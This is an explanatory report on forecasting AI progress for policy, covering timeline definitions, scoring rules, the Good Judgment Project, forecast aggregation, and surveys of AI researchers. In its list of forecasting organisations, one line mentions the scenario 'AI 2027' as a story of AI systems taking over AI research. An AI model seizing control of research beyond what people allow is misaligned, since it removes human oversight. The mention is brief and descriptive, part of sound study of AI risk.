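# Forecasting AI progress for strategy: methods, skill and the shortage of forecasters

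## What AI forecasting is and what strategists want from it

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach given abilities, how quickly people will adopt those systems, and how this will affect economies and national security. Governments, AI companies and research funders rely on it because many of their decisions take years to have an effect.

One such decision is whether to set up a government unit that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities. Suppose hiring and equipping the staff takes two years, so a unit begun at the end of 2026 opens at the end of 2028. Suppose also that advisers have in mind one dangerous ability that present models lack, and give it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 18% by the end of 2029 and 50% by the end of 2033. If the government starts at once, there is a 10% risk that the ability arrives before the unit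 opens. If it waits a year for better evidence, the risk is 18%. Ministers can weigh the extra eight percentage points of risk against the money saved by waiting. If the advisers saw almost no chance of the ability arriving before 2040, waiting a year would add almost no risk.

The British government set up a testing body, the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing technical talent into government at lower pay than industry offers, but notes that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. Without that access, a testing unit could open on time and have nothing to test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, counts testing capacity among the investments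 worth making whether very powerful AI arrives in 2030 or in 2050. If that is right, ministers can decide whether to build a testing unit without a forecast, but they still need one to decide how fast to build it and what to give up for it.

### The basic terms

A forecast is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, for an outcome that someone can later check, such as "There is an 18% chance that a model passes this test by the end of 2029." "AI will soon change everything" is not a forecast because it states no probability and is too vague to check.

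An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined ability, and the advisers' three figures are points on one. The median is the date by which there is a 50% chance of arrival, which the advisers put at the end of 2033. Newspapers and policy papers usually quote only the median, but the testing unit, like anyone with a two-year lead time, needs the early part of the distribution. A second group of advisers could share the 2033 median but put the chance at 2% by the end of 2028 and 4% by the end of 2029. A year's delay would then add two percentage points of risk, instead of the eight implied by the first group's figures.

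Surveys involve another median, the middle answer in a group of people. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) worked out for each expert the year by which a development had an even chance of happening. For reliable weather forecasts, the middle expert's year was 1975, so 1975 is a median of medians. A quarter of the experts named a year before 1972 and a quarter named a year after 1988. The span between those years measures how much the experts differed, not how unsure each of them was.

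A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. On MMLU, a well-known and broad multiple-choice exam, the best models went from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the 90% or so that human experts reach. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score near the ceiling. A forecaster can use that record as a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in similar past cases, and then adjust for whatever makes a new benchmark harder. For an event without precedent, she has to choose a class of past cases that is only loosely similar, and two sensible people may choose differently.

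Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means here AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better. OpenAI's founding charter has a similar definition, but other people put the bar elsewhere:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the usual term in surveys of AI researchers, means machines that outperform humans at every task.
- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. In 2025 they scored the OpenAI model GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps.
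- Transformative AI is a matter of effects, for instance a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

A system could meet one of these definitions years before another, so a date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says which definition she is using. The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecasts for two descriptions of very advanced AI were 69 years apart.

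### Three events behind one date

People also use one name for forecasts of different stages of the same development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages, in a text that language models mostly drafted and the researchers then checked. A capability exists as soon as any system has it, probably inside the company that built the system, and perhaps before anyone can prove it in a controlled test. Deployment comes when widely used products and working routines include the capability. Transformation begins when AI measurably changes productivity, employment, security or relations between states on a large scale.

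Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, and economists mostly forecast when it will transform the economy. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" can therefore both be right. In 2030 some company may have a system that can do most paid work as well as people do. Employers would then have to reorganise jobs around it, regulators would have to allow it, manufacturers would have to build robots for physical work, and unions and voters might resist. Employment could stay near its previous trend for another fifteen years. Productivity across American manufacturing similarly rose only two to four decades after factories began to electrify.

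The two forecasts are compatible only because AGI is defined by what a system *can* do. If AGI meant AI that performs most paid work, then AGI in 2030 would mean a major labour impact in 2030, and the forecasts would conflict. The forecasters may still disagree about AGI itself. The economist may accept the computer scientist's date and expect slow uptake, or she may think 2030 is much too early. Her forecast of 2045 is consistent with either view. To find out which she holds, one has to ask both forecasters for a date at each stage.

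It is an open question how long the gaps between stages will be for AI. Software spreads faster than electric motors, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Very capable systems might also help with their own deployment. The AI Security Institute has measured how long it takes models that anyone can download to match the hacking-related skills of the leading closed models. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. These figures measure when models become available, not how much they are used, so they do little to refute the economist. They matter a great deal to the testing unit, though, because if a closed model comes out with a dangerous skill of this kind, officials may have about half a year before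 a comparable model is free to download. A unit that takes two years to staff would not be ready in time if hiring began then.

The unit's planners may have little use for an AGI date. Systems well short of AGI could still be dangerous in computer security or biology, so Sarma and colleagues would base security policy on specific capabilities as soon as those capabilities exist. Policy on jobs and training can wait for later signs.

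### Where the practice comes from

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces modern technology forecasting to *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 survey of military technology by a committee under Theodore von Kármán for the US Army Air Forces. RAND, which began in the late 1940s as an adviser to the Air Force, then developed the Delphi method. Experts answer questionnaires separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own answers. This keeps a dominant personality from swaying the group. Gordon and Helmer used the method with 82 respondents in six panels, over four rounds about two months apart. Their automation panel considered a machine that would score above 150 on IQ tests, and their sketch of the year 2000 included "high-IQ machines". Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for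 the Future?*, counts automatic translation and artificial organs among the study's successes. But the experts also expected a world population of 8 billion by 2100, and it was already 7.8 billion when she wrote. Delphi was better at producing agreement than at showing whether the agreement was well founded. The experts' median date for the widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 in successive rounds, after the organisers had reworded the question and shared the dissenters' reasons. Hundreds of Delphi studies still followed, as RAND noted in a later critique of its own method.

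Moore's law, which dates from 1965, offered a way to forecast without polling anyone, by extending the past rate of improvement in computer chips. This works as long as the forces behind the trend persist. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil applied the idea to AI and argued that human-level machines would follow once ordinary hardware matched the computing capacity of the brain, an argument that left out algorithms and training data. Neither polling nor trend extrapolation included systematic scorekeeping. Forecasting tournaments introduced it, above all the one that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Entrants gave probabilities on questions with checkable answers, and the organisers tracked who was accurate. Some people and some methods did substantially better than the baselines. Forecasters of AGI have no such record because, as Sarma and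 colleagues put it, one cannot calibrate a forecaster on AGI directly. The best available substitute is a forecaster's record on nearer milestones.

### Who makes the forecasts

Six organisations come up again and again in the field:

- Epoch AI keeps public databases on the computing power, cost and performance of AI models, and builds forecasting models from them.
- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI systems and measures their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a given success rate.
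- The Forecasting Research Institute runs studies of experts and of superforecasters, people with top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and puts questions to the same panel of AI experts repeatedly to see how their views change.
- Metaculus is a website where members of the public enter probabilities, which it combines into a community forecast.
- Good Judgment is a company that grew out of the winning team in the IARPA tournament and sells forecasts by superforecasters.
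- The AI Futures Project publishes timeline models and scenarios, among them *AI 2027*, a detailed story of AI systems taking over AI research.

Their forecasts mostly concern the first stage, when a capability comes to exist, and the dates vary widely. In early 2026 the Metaculus community's median for AGI was about 2033, using criteria that are easier to meet than those in many definitions. The median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2023 survey was 2047. Some heads of leading AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

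### What strategists ask for

The defence officials who commissioned the National Research Council study wanted support for decisions through more "lead time for awareness", meaning warning early enough to act on. The committee argued that accuracy is a poor test of a forecast, since nobody can know it in advance. It considered a forecast successful if the decisions that rest on it turn out better than they would have without it. This is a sensible standard for a ministry, but the committee conceded that it has the same problem, because whether a decision was good also becomes clear only in hindsight.

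How precise a forecast strategists need depends on the decision they face. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* puts the arrival of AGI plausibly between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, and on that basis urges the President of the European Commission to order a report on preparedness. A ten-year range is precise enough to justify a study but not to set a hiring date. Strategists also want to know whether their own actions would make a difference. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance can't tell from that figure whether a new law would lower it. She needs a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an event if another event happens or a policy is adopted.

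A strategist often gets her forecast from someone with a stake in it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes policy exercises in which the players faced a Chinese crash programme to build AGI and an American company seeking government support. The company made claims about what AI could soon do, and the Chinese timetable implied similar ones. The players had to decide whether to believe these claims, and their recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

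Real officials in that position would need to know how forecasters arrive at their dates and how much to trust those dates. They would also need colleagues who can make their own forecasts, or at least find the weak point in someone else's. Few people in AI policy can do either, and the reason for this shortage is as much a question for AI strategy as the dates themselves.

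## How forecasting skill is measured and trained

To test whether an adviser can forecast, someone has to record her probabilities and compare them with the outcomes. One outcome shows very little about her skill. If she gave an event a 70% chance and it did not happen, she may have judged badly, or it may have been one of the three in ten such events that she expected not to happen. Distinguishing poor judgment from chance takes many questions and a rule that gives each forecast a numerical score based on the outcome.

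### Two scoring rules

The usual rule is the Brier score. For one question it is

(f − x)²

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over all her questions, and lower is better. Someone who gives an event 90% scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. The main alternative is the logarithmic score:

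−ln(f) if the event happens, −ln(1 − f) if it does not

As with the Brier score, a lower logarithmic score is better. The two rules treat moderate errors similarly but differ on extreme ones. When an event doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 90% to 99% increases the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic score, from 2.3 to 4.6. A forecast of 100% gives an infinite logarithmic score, and the forecaster's average then stays infinite however accurate later forecasts are. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by counting every 0% as 1% and every 100% as 99%.

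Under both rules, a forecaster who wants the best expected score should state what she believes. Let p be her real belief and f the number she states. Her expected Brier score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and (f − p)² is zero only when f equals p, so her expected Brier score is lowest when she reports p. The expected logarithmic score changes with f at the rate (f − p)/(f(1 − f)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so that score is also lowest at p. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose a ministry averaged the gap between f and x, and an adviser thought an event 70% likely. Her expected gap would be 0.42 if she said 70% and only 0.30 if she said 100%, so she could improve her expected score by exaggerating. Under the Brier rule, the same exaggeration worsens her expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

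This protection fails when a contest rewards only the winners. With thousands of entrants, the winner will usually be someone whose bold forecasts turned out to be right. A contestant who cares more about finishing first than about her average score may therefore state 90% when she believes 75%.

### Calibration, discrimination and base uncertainty

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer the same five questions about the coming year.

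| Will this happen by 31 December? | Ana | Ben | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model scores 90% on a certain coding benchmark | 40% | 80% | Yes |
| A certain company releases its next flagship model | 40% | 80% | Yes |
| A freely downloadable model tops the same benchmark | 40% | 80% | No |
| A court orders a company to withdraw a model | 40% | 10% | No |
| A law that requires licences for AI developers takes effect | 40% | 10% | No |

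Ana's Brier score is 0.24 and Ben's is 0.148. To see where the difference comes from, sort each person's forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Group k holds n_k forecasts at probability f_k, and o_k is the share of those events that happened. Let o be the share of all N events that happened, here two in five. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − o_k)² + o(1 − o) − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − o)²

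The three terms are, in order, calibration error, base uncertainty and discrimination.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.015 |
| Base uncertainty (same for both) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0 | 0.107 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.148 |
| Average logarithmic score | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Base uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is greatest when half the events happen and zero when all or none do, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Ana is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the events she gave a 40% chance came true, but her forecasts don't help a minister decide which of the five to prepare for. Ben separated the likely events from the unlikely ones, which improved his score by more than his small calibration error worsened it. Part of that error was unavoidable, because no group of three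 events can come true exactly 80% of the time.

The choice of scoring rule can change the ranking. If Ben had said 99% for the downloadable model, his Brier score would have risen to 0.216, still better than Ana's, but his average logarithmic score would have risen to 1.05, much worse than hers. A government that could survive many small errors but not one confident error has some reason to prefer the logarithmic rule.

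### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that people can learn to score well comes from the forecasting tournament that IARPA ran from 2011. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, beat four other university teams to win it. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments that the project ran during the tournament's first two years. Volunteers gave probabilities on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise them until each question closed. All the volunteers had a degree, almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men, so they were not representative of the public.

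The first year began with 2,246 people. The researchers randomly assigned each person to probability training, training in thinking through scenarios, or no training. The training took about 45 minutes. Each person was also randomly assigned to work alone, work alone but see other people's forecasts, join a team of up to 25, or trade in a prediction market. In the second year the researchers kept the most effective arrangements and added five teams of twelve for the first superforecasters, who were the 60 best performers of the first year, five from each condition.

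The scores below are from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month. The project used Brier's original version of the score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.5 on this scale.

| | Forecasts made in the question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
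| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams of superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Over the tournament's four years, training improved the scores of people who worked alone by 6% to 12%. That is a modest gain, but a good one for less than an hour of training. Working in teams made a bigger difference. The superforecasters, who worked in teams, were as accurate in the first week of a question as people working alone were in the last, so anyone using their forecasts got the same accuracy weeks sooner.

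Training and teamwork improved both calibration and discrimination, and the superforecasters' lead came largely from better discrimination. Some overconfidence remained. When forecasters assigned an outcome a 100% probability during the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

The random assignment makes it reasonable to say that training and teamwork caused the improvement. The superforecasters' result is harder to interpret because all the top performers were put into elite teams, leaving no comparison group to show how well they would have done alone. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they did not fall back towards the average for two years running, whereas people who owe their rank to luck normally do. Working in elite teams may have hidden some decline. For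 the project's other forecasters, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44 between a person's rank in one season and the next.

Critics have also questioned the effects of training and teamwork, because forecasters chose which questions to answer and when. Hauenstein and colleagues argued in 2024 that some people may have looked skilful because they picked easy questions and answered late, when news had made the outcome almost certain, as Mellers explains in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*. When the critics adjusted for this behaviour, the effects shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. The original researchers had already addressed part of this objection by comparing people only with others on the same question. They still found both effects after adjusting for the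 date of each person's first forecast and the number of updates. The dispute remains open, and Mellers proposes to settle it in a joint study with the critics. The objection applies less to the superforecasters' record, because they already led in the first week, when nobody can have waited for news. They also answered 95 questions each, compared with 61 for members of ordinary teams, so they had less room to pick easy ones.

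### What good forecasters do

Probability training taught people to begin with a base rate. If six of the last twenty coding benchmarks reached 90% within a year of release, a forecaster starts with a 30% chance that the next one will too, then considers what is special about it. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than a hundred books and articles, singles out this part of the training as especially useful.

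One of the tournament's questions illustrates the method. In September 2011, forecasters had to estimate the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the share of past four-month periods in which this had happened, and lowered the figure as the weeks passed. Lowering it was correct, because a steady risk of 20% over four months leaves only about 5% for the last month. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, where 2 is the worst possible score, and untrained people working alone did slightly better with 1.31. One bad score doesn't discredit the method, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

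Good forecasters also break a question into parts. To estimate the chance that a company will release a model that passes some test this year, a forecaster might assume an 80% chance of any release and a 50% chance that the model passes if it is released, then multiply them to get 40%. Separating the two estimates also shows her where she disagrees with a colleague who says 10%. This habit is one of the "ten commandments" that Tetlock drew from interviews with superforecasters (listed in full in *Asking Better Questions*, Dardaman and Gupta, 2023). Interviews are weaker evidence than an experiment, and the project never tested this habit separately from the rest of its training.

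The third habit is to revise often and by small amounts. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question on average, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. A forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance might read a report that is one and a half times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not. She should then move only to 50%, because her odds go from 2:3 to 1:1. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, people who typically made larger revisions tended to have larger errors on a separate set of questions (a correlation of 0.45). This made revision size among the strongest signs of skill that an organiser can observe before any outcome is known. People who made more forecasts per question tended to have smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). But people whose first forecasts are good have less to correct, so small revisions may be partly a result of skill, and a poor forecaster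 would not necessarily gain by copying them.

Talent matters less than one might expect, at least among educated volunteers. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 forecasters over two years. Accuracy correlated at about 0.22 with both intelligence and political knowledge, 0.17 with training and 0.30 with team membership. The correlation between accuracy and scores on a pattern-recognition test fell from 0.22 in the first 50 questions to 0.10 in the last 50, which suggests that practice made up for some of the difference in ability.

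### Combining forecasts

The project's official entries combined many people's forecasts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the team also "extremized" the combined forecasts, moving them away from 50%. A simple version squares the odds. Suppose three forecasters give an event 60%, 70% and 80%. Their average is 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, which is 2.33. Squaring that gives 5.44, which converts back to a probability of 5.44/6.44, or about 84%. An organiser can use a power other than 2, choosing whichever would have worked best on past questions. A power of 1 leaves the average unchanged.

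A combined forecast can reasonably be more confident than the average member of the group because each member may know something that the others don't. Suppose all three began at 50% and each then found a different, independent piece of evidence. Someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds, 1.5 × 2.33 × 4 = 14, and arrive at 93%. If they had all read the same article and differed only through careless judgment, the average of 70% would be about right. Most real groups fall between these two cases, as does the 84% forecast. Averages also drift towards the middle because a person who ought to say 97% can err upwards by only three points but downwards by many more.

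Extremizing can go badly wrong for rare events. If an event has a base rate of 5% and three advisers each say 30% because each holds a separate clue, then each clue has multiplied the odds by about eight, and together the clues would justify 97%. Extremizing would instead move the average of 30% down to 16%. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, merging scattered information therefore requires an estimate of what the forecasters believed before they found it, usually the base rate. For an event without precedent, such as the arrival of AGI, people disagree about that estimate too. Mellers and colleagues explain that the project's own best method extremized forecasts, but also gave some forecasters more weight than others and discounted older forecasts.

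### How many questions it takes

Suppose one forecaster's true Brier score is 0.03 better than another's, on the ordinary scale from 0 to 1. That is close to the gap between untrained teams and untrained individuals in the middle weeks of the tournament's questions, which was 0.07 on the doubled scale. On any single question luck swamps the gap. If the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, the number of independent questions needed to detect it is

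n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.03)² = 14² = 196

To pass the usual 5% test, the average difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, and the extra 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing when the gap is real. This requires about 200 questions, though 100 would be enough for a gap of 0.042. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post by a former participant in the project, similarly reports that telling good forecasters from lucky ones takes around 100 questions, and took the project nine months.

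Differences in forecasting skill show up sooner between groups than between individuals. After 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two-year period. Much of the individual luck averages out across a hundred people, but not when an employer is choosing between two applicants.

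A paper also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour exam meant to find good forecasters without a tournament lasting months. Organisers can also score people by how close their forecasts are to the group's consensus, which requires no outcomes. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, these scores had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on other questions. But people get lower scores under this method for being right when the group is wrong, and they may be the forecasters a strategist most wants.

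All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Questions about AI often are not. If a new training method makes models much better in one year, then benchmark scores, product releases and company revenues may all beat expectations together, and a forecaster who expected fast progress will look good on every question at once. To see what this does to the evidence, let d be the difference between two people's scores on a question. Suppose it has variance σ² on every question and a correlation r between any two. The average of n such differences then has the variance

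(1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)r]

With m independent questions the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent questions that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 50 questions and a correlation of 0.3, m is 50/15.7, so the set is equivalent to about three independent questions. The smallest gap detectable with the same reliability would then be about 0.24, which is nearly the full gap between a perfect forecaster and one who always says 50%. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here. To match 200 independent questions, r would have to be below 0.005.

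The value of 0.3 is illustrative, not measured. An organiser can reduce the problem by spreading the 50 questions over ten unrelated subjects, with five on each. If the correlation of 0.3 then holds only within a subject, the questions carry about as much information as 23 independent ones, instead of three. She might ask about chip exports, court rulings, robot sales and the finances of AI companies as well as benchmark scores, and spread the questions over several years. But the record would then show skill at forecasting AI news in general. A strategist who wants to know who is right about the speed of progress would still get roughly one independent observation from each fast or slow year, however many benchmarks the questions cover.

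### From short questions to ten-year ones

A forecaster may have a proven record on questions that closed within months. A ministry that wants to know when AI will reach some dangerous ability has to decide how well that record predicts the forecaster's accuracy over ten years.

Part of forecasting skill seems to be general. When Mellers and colleagues grouped the tournament's questions by region, format and length, people who did well on one type of question tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor explained much of the pattern. However, the longest question was open for 418 days. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts (2005) mostly covered forecasts of one to five years. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite its correlations between short-term and long-term performance, which were 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. The second figure means that short-term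 discrimination accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in long-term discrimination. The correlations between performance inside and outside an expert's own field were slightly lower, at 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination.

Hardly anyone has scored forecasts over longer periods. Luke Muehlhauser's *How feasible is long-range forecasting* looked for evidence in old forecasting exercises and found little, because most forecasts were too vague to check and few came with probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues were able to score probabilities that experts and non-experts gave in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts covered which countries would become declared nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for the others, and nearly all of their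 lead was in discrimination. Specialists in border disputes did no better than the others, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.

This is encouraging for technical experts, but the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The nuclear specialists' advantage depends on three events, the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the North Korean test of 2006. The statistical test treated 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, but many of them share an outcome, so, as with other correlated questions, they provide less evidence than 126 independent observations would. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and AI has not been slow-moving. They did not test whether the people who were good at short-term questions also did well over 25 years.

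The skill may carry over badly to long-range questions. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, points out that nobody gets quick feedback on ten-year questions, and that short-term questions may teach the wrong habits. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for the next three months and may be poor advice for the next ten years. A track record can even favour the worse forecaster. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 2% a year, and one person forecasts 2% every year while another forecasts 0%. There is a 67% chance that twenty years pass without the catastrophe, in which case the person who forecast 0% will have the better Brier score. Sempere also quotes Tetlock's 2015 judgment that there was no evidence of anyone predicting geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". The nuclear results,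 which came later, are a partial exception.

Calibration probably carries over better than discrimination, because much of it comes from arithmetic and self-discipline that work over any period. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A person who doesn't know how to calculate this will give poor long-range forecasts on any subject, but training can teach it. A forecaster can't discriminate between an ability that AI will reach in three years and one that will take fifteen unless she knows what is holding each of them back, and correct answers about elections don't show that she knows this. The ministry would do well to ask its forecaster for a scored record and then question her closely about how AI systems improve, or pair her with someone who builds them.

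## Surveys, expert panels and prediction markets

A ministry can survey thousands of the people who build AI systems. To include proven forecasters as well, it can put both groups on a panel, or look up the odds on a forecasting website or a betting market. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive now range from the early 2030s to the next century, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions.

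### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to every author it could reach from six leading AI research venues, about 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents to take part. Test respondents had already tried the questions while explaining aloud how they interpreted them, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey received responses from 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%.

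AI Impacts put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. This let the team cover more subjects and test whether comparable groups answered differently when the wording changed.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* counts machines as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) only if they work unaided and cost less than human workers. It asked respondents to consider when HLMI would be feasible, not when people would adopt it, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and others gave the chance of HLMI by each of three set dates. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each of the 1,714 sets of three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% chance in 2047.

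Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls. Suppose two of five researchers are certain that HLMI will arrive by 2040, while the other three give it a 20% chance by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2080. The average chance by 2040 is 52%, so the averaged curve has its median just before 2040, but the middle researcher's own median is 2080. Both figures are fair summaries of the same five forecasts, and a newspaper could report either as "the median".

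Self-selection is the most common complaint about these surveys. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers unconcerned about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. The possible error is large. About 15 of every 100 people invited responded, and half of those gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly severe. AI Impacts therefore knows of only seven or eight people per 100 invited who hold that view. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the true number could be anywhere from about 8 to about 92.

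AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject did not produce the result. A response rate of 15% is also normal for a mailing of this size. These points are a good defense of the survey's risk estimates but a weaker one of its dates. The most useful evidence on dates is that people who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as others to respond, and that they expected HLMI earlier. Their underrepresentation would make the survey's date slightly too late. Researchers may also have declined to respond for reasons unrelated to where they studied, which a comparison of backgrounds can't detect.

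### What wording does to the date

AI Impacts asked another random group of respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. The median for this "full automation of labour" was 2116, against 2047 for HLMI. The two dates are inconsistent, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task would also beat them at every occupation.

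Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts asked when occupations would become *automatable*, not when employers would automate them. Differences between respondents can't explain the gap either, because the survey assigned the questions at random. The gap may arise because the full-automation question followed others about particular jobs, such as AI researcher, and it is easier to think of something a machine would get wrong in a particular job than in "every task". If so, the researchers had no settled view for the survey to measure, and their guesses depended on the wording.

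Even when the definition stays the same, the wording of the question can shift the forecast date by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma and colleagues. People asked how likely the milestone is by a set date tend to give later timelines than people asked when it will reach a set probability. An official who sees a ten-year gap between two surveys' medians should therefore compare the questionnaires before concluding that experts have changed their minds.

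AI Impacts has kept its survey wording almost unchanged, so the trend in its results is more informative than any single date. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives a median of 2059 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), only two years earlier than in the 2016 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that over the next year the HLMI median moved more than a decade earlier, and the date for full automation moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, which probably explains much of the change, though AI Impacts also widened its pool from two venues to six. Full automation had also looked distant in the 2016 survey, where the median respondent put it 100 years away (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

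AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought". On one question the researchers were still far too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, the month the survey results came out, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. When a field changes this quickly, survey results that take 21 months to publish are already out of date when they appear.

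### A tournament and a standing panel

A survey takes each researcher about 15 minutes, and nobody challenges the answers. By contrast, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months on questions about threats to humanity. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), participants went through four stages, working in teams to improve their forecasts and written reasons. They could win prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

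The outcomes of questions about distant dates such as 2100 will come too late to reward accurate forecasters, so for these questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives people a reason to take such questions seriously now, but it puts dissenters at the same disadvantage as scoring people against a group's consensus.

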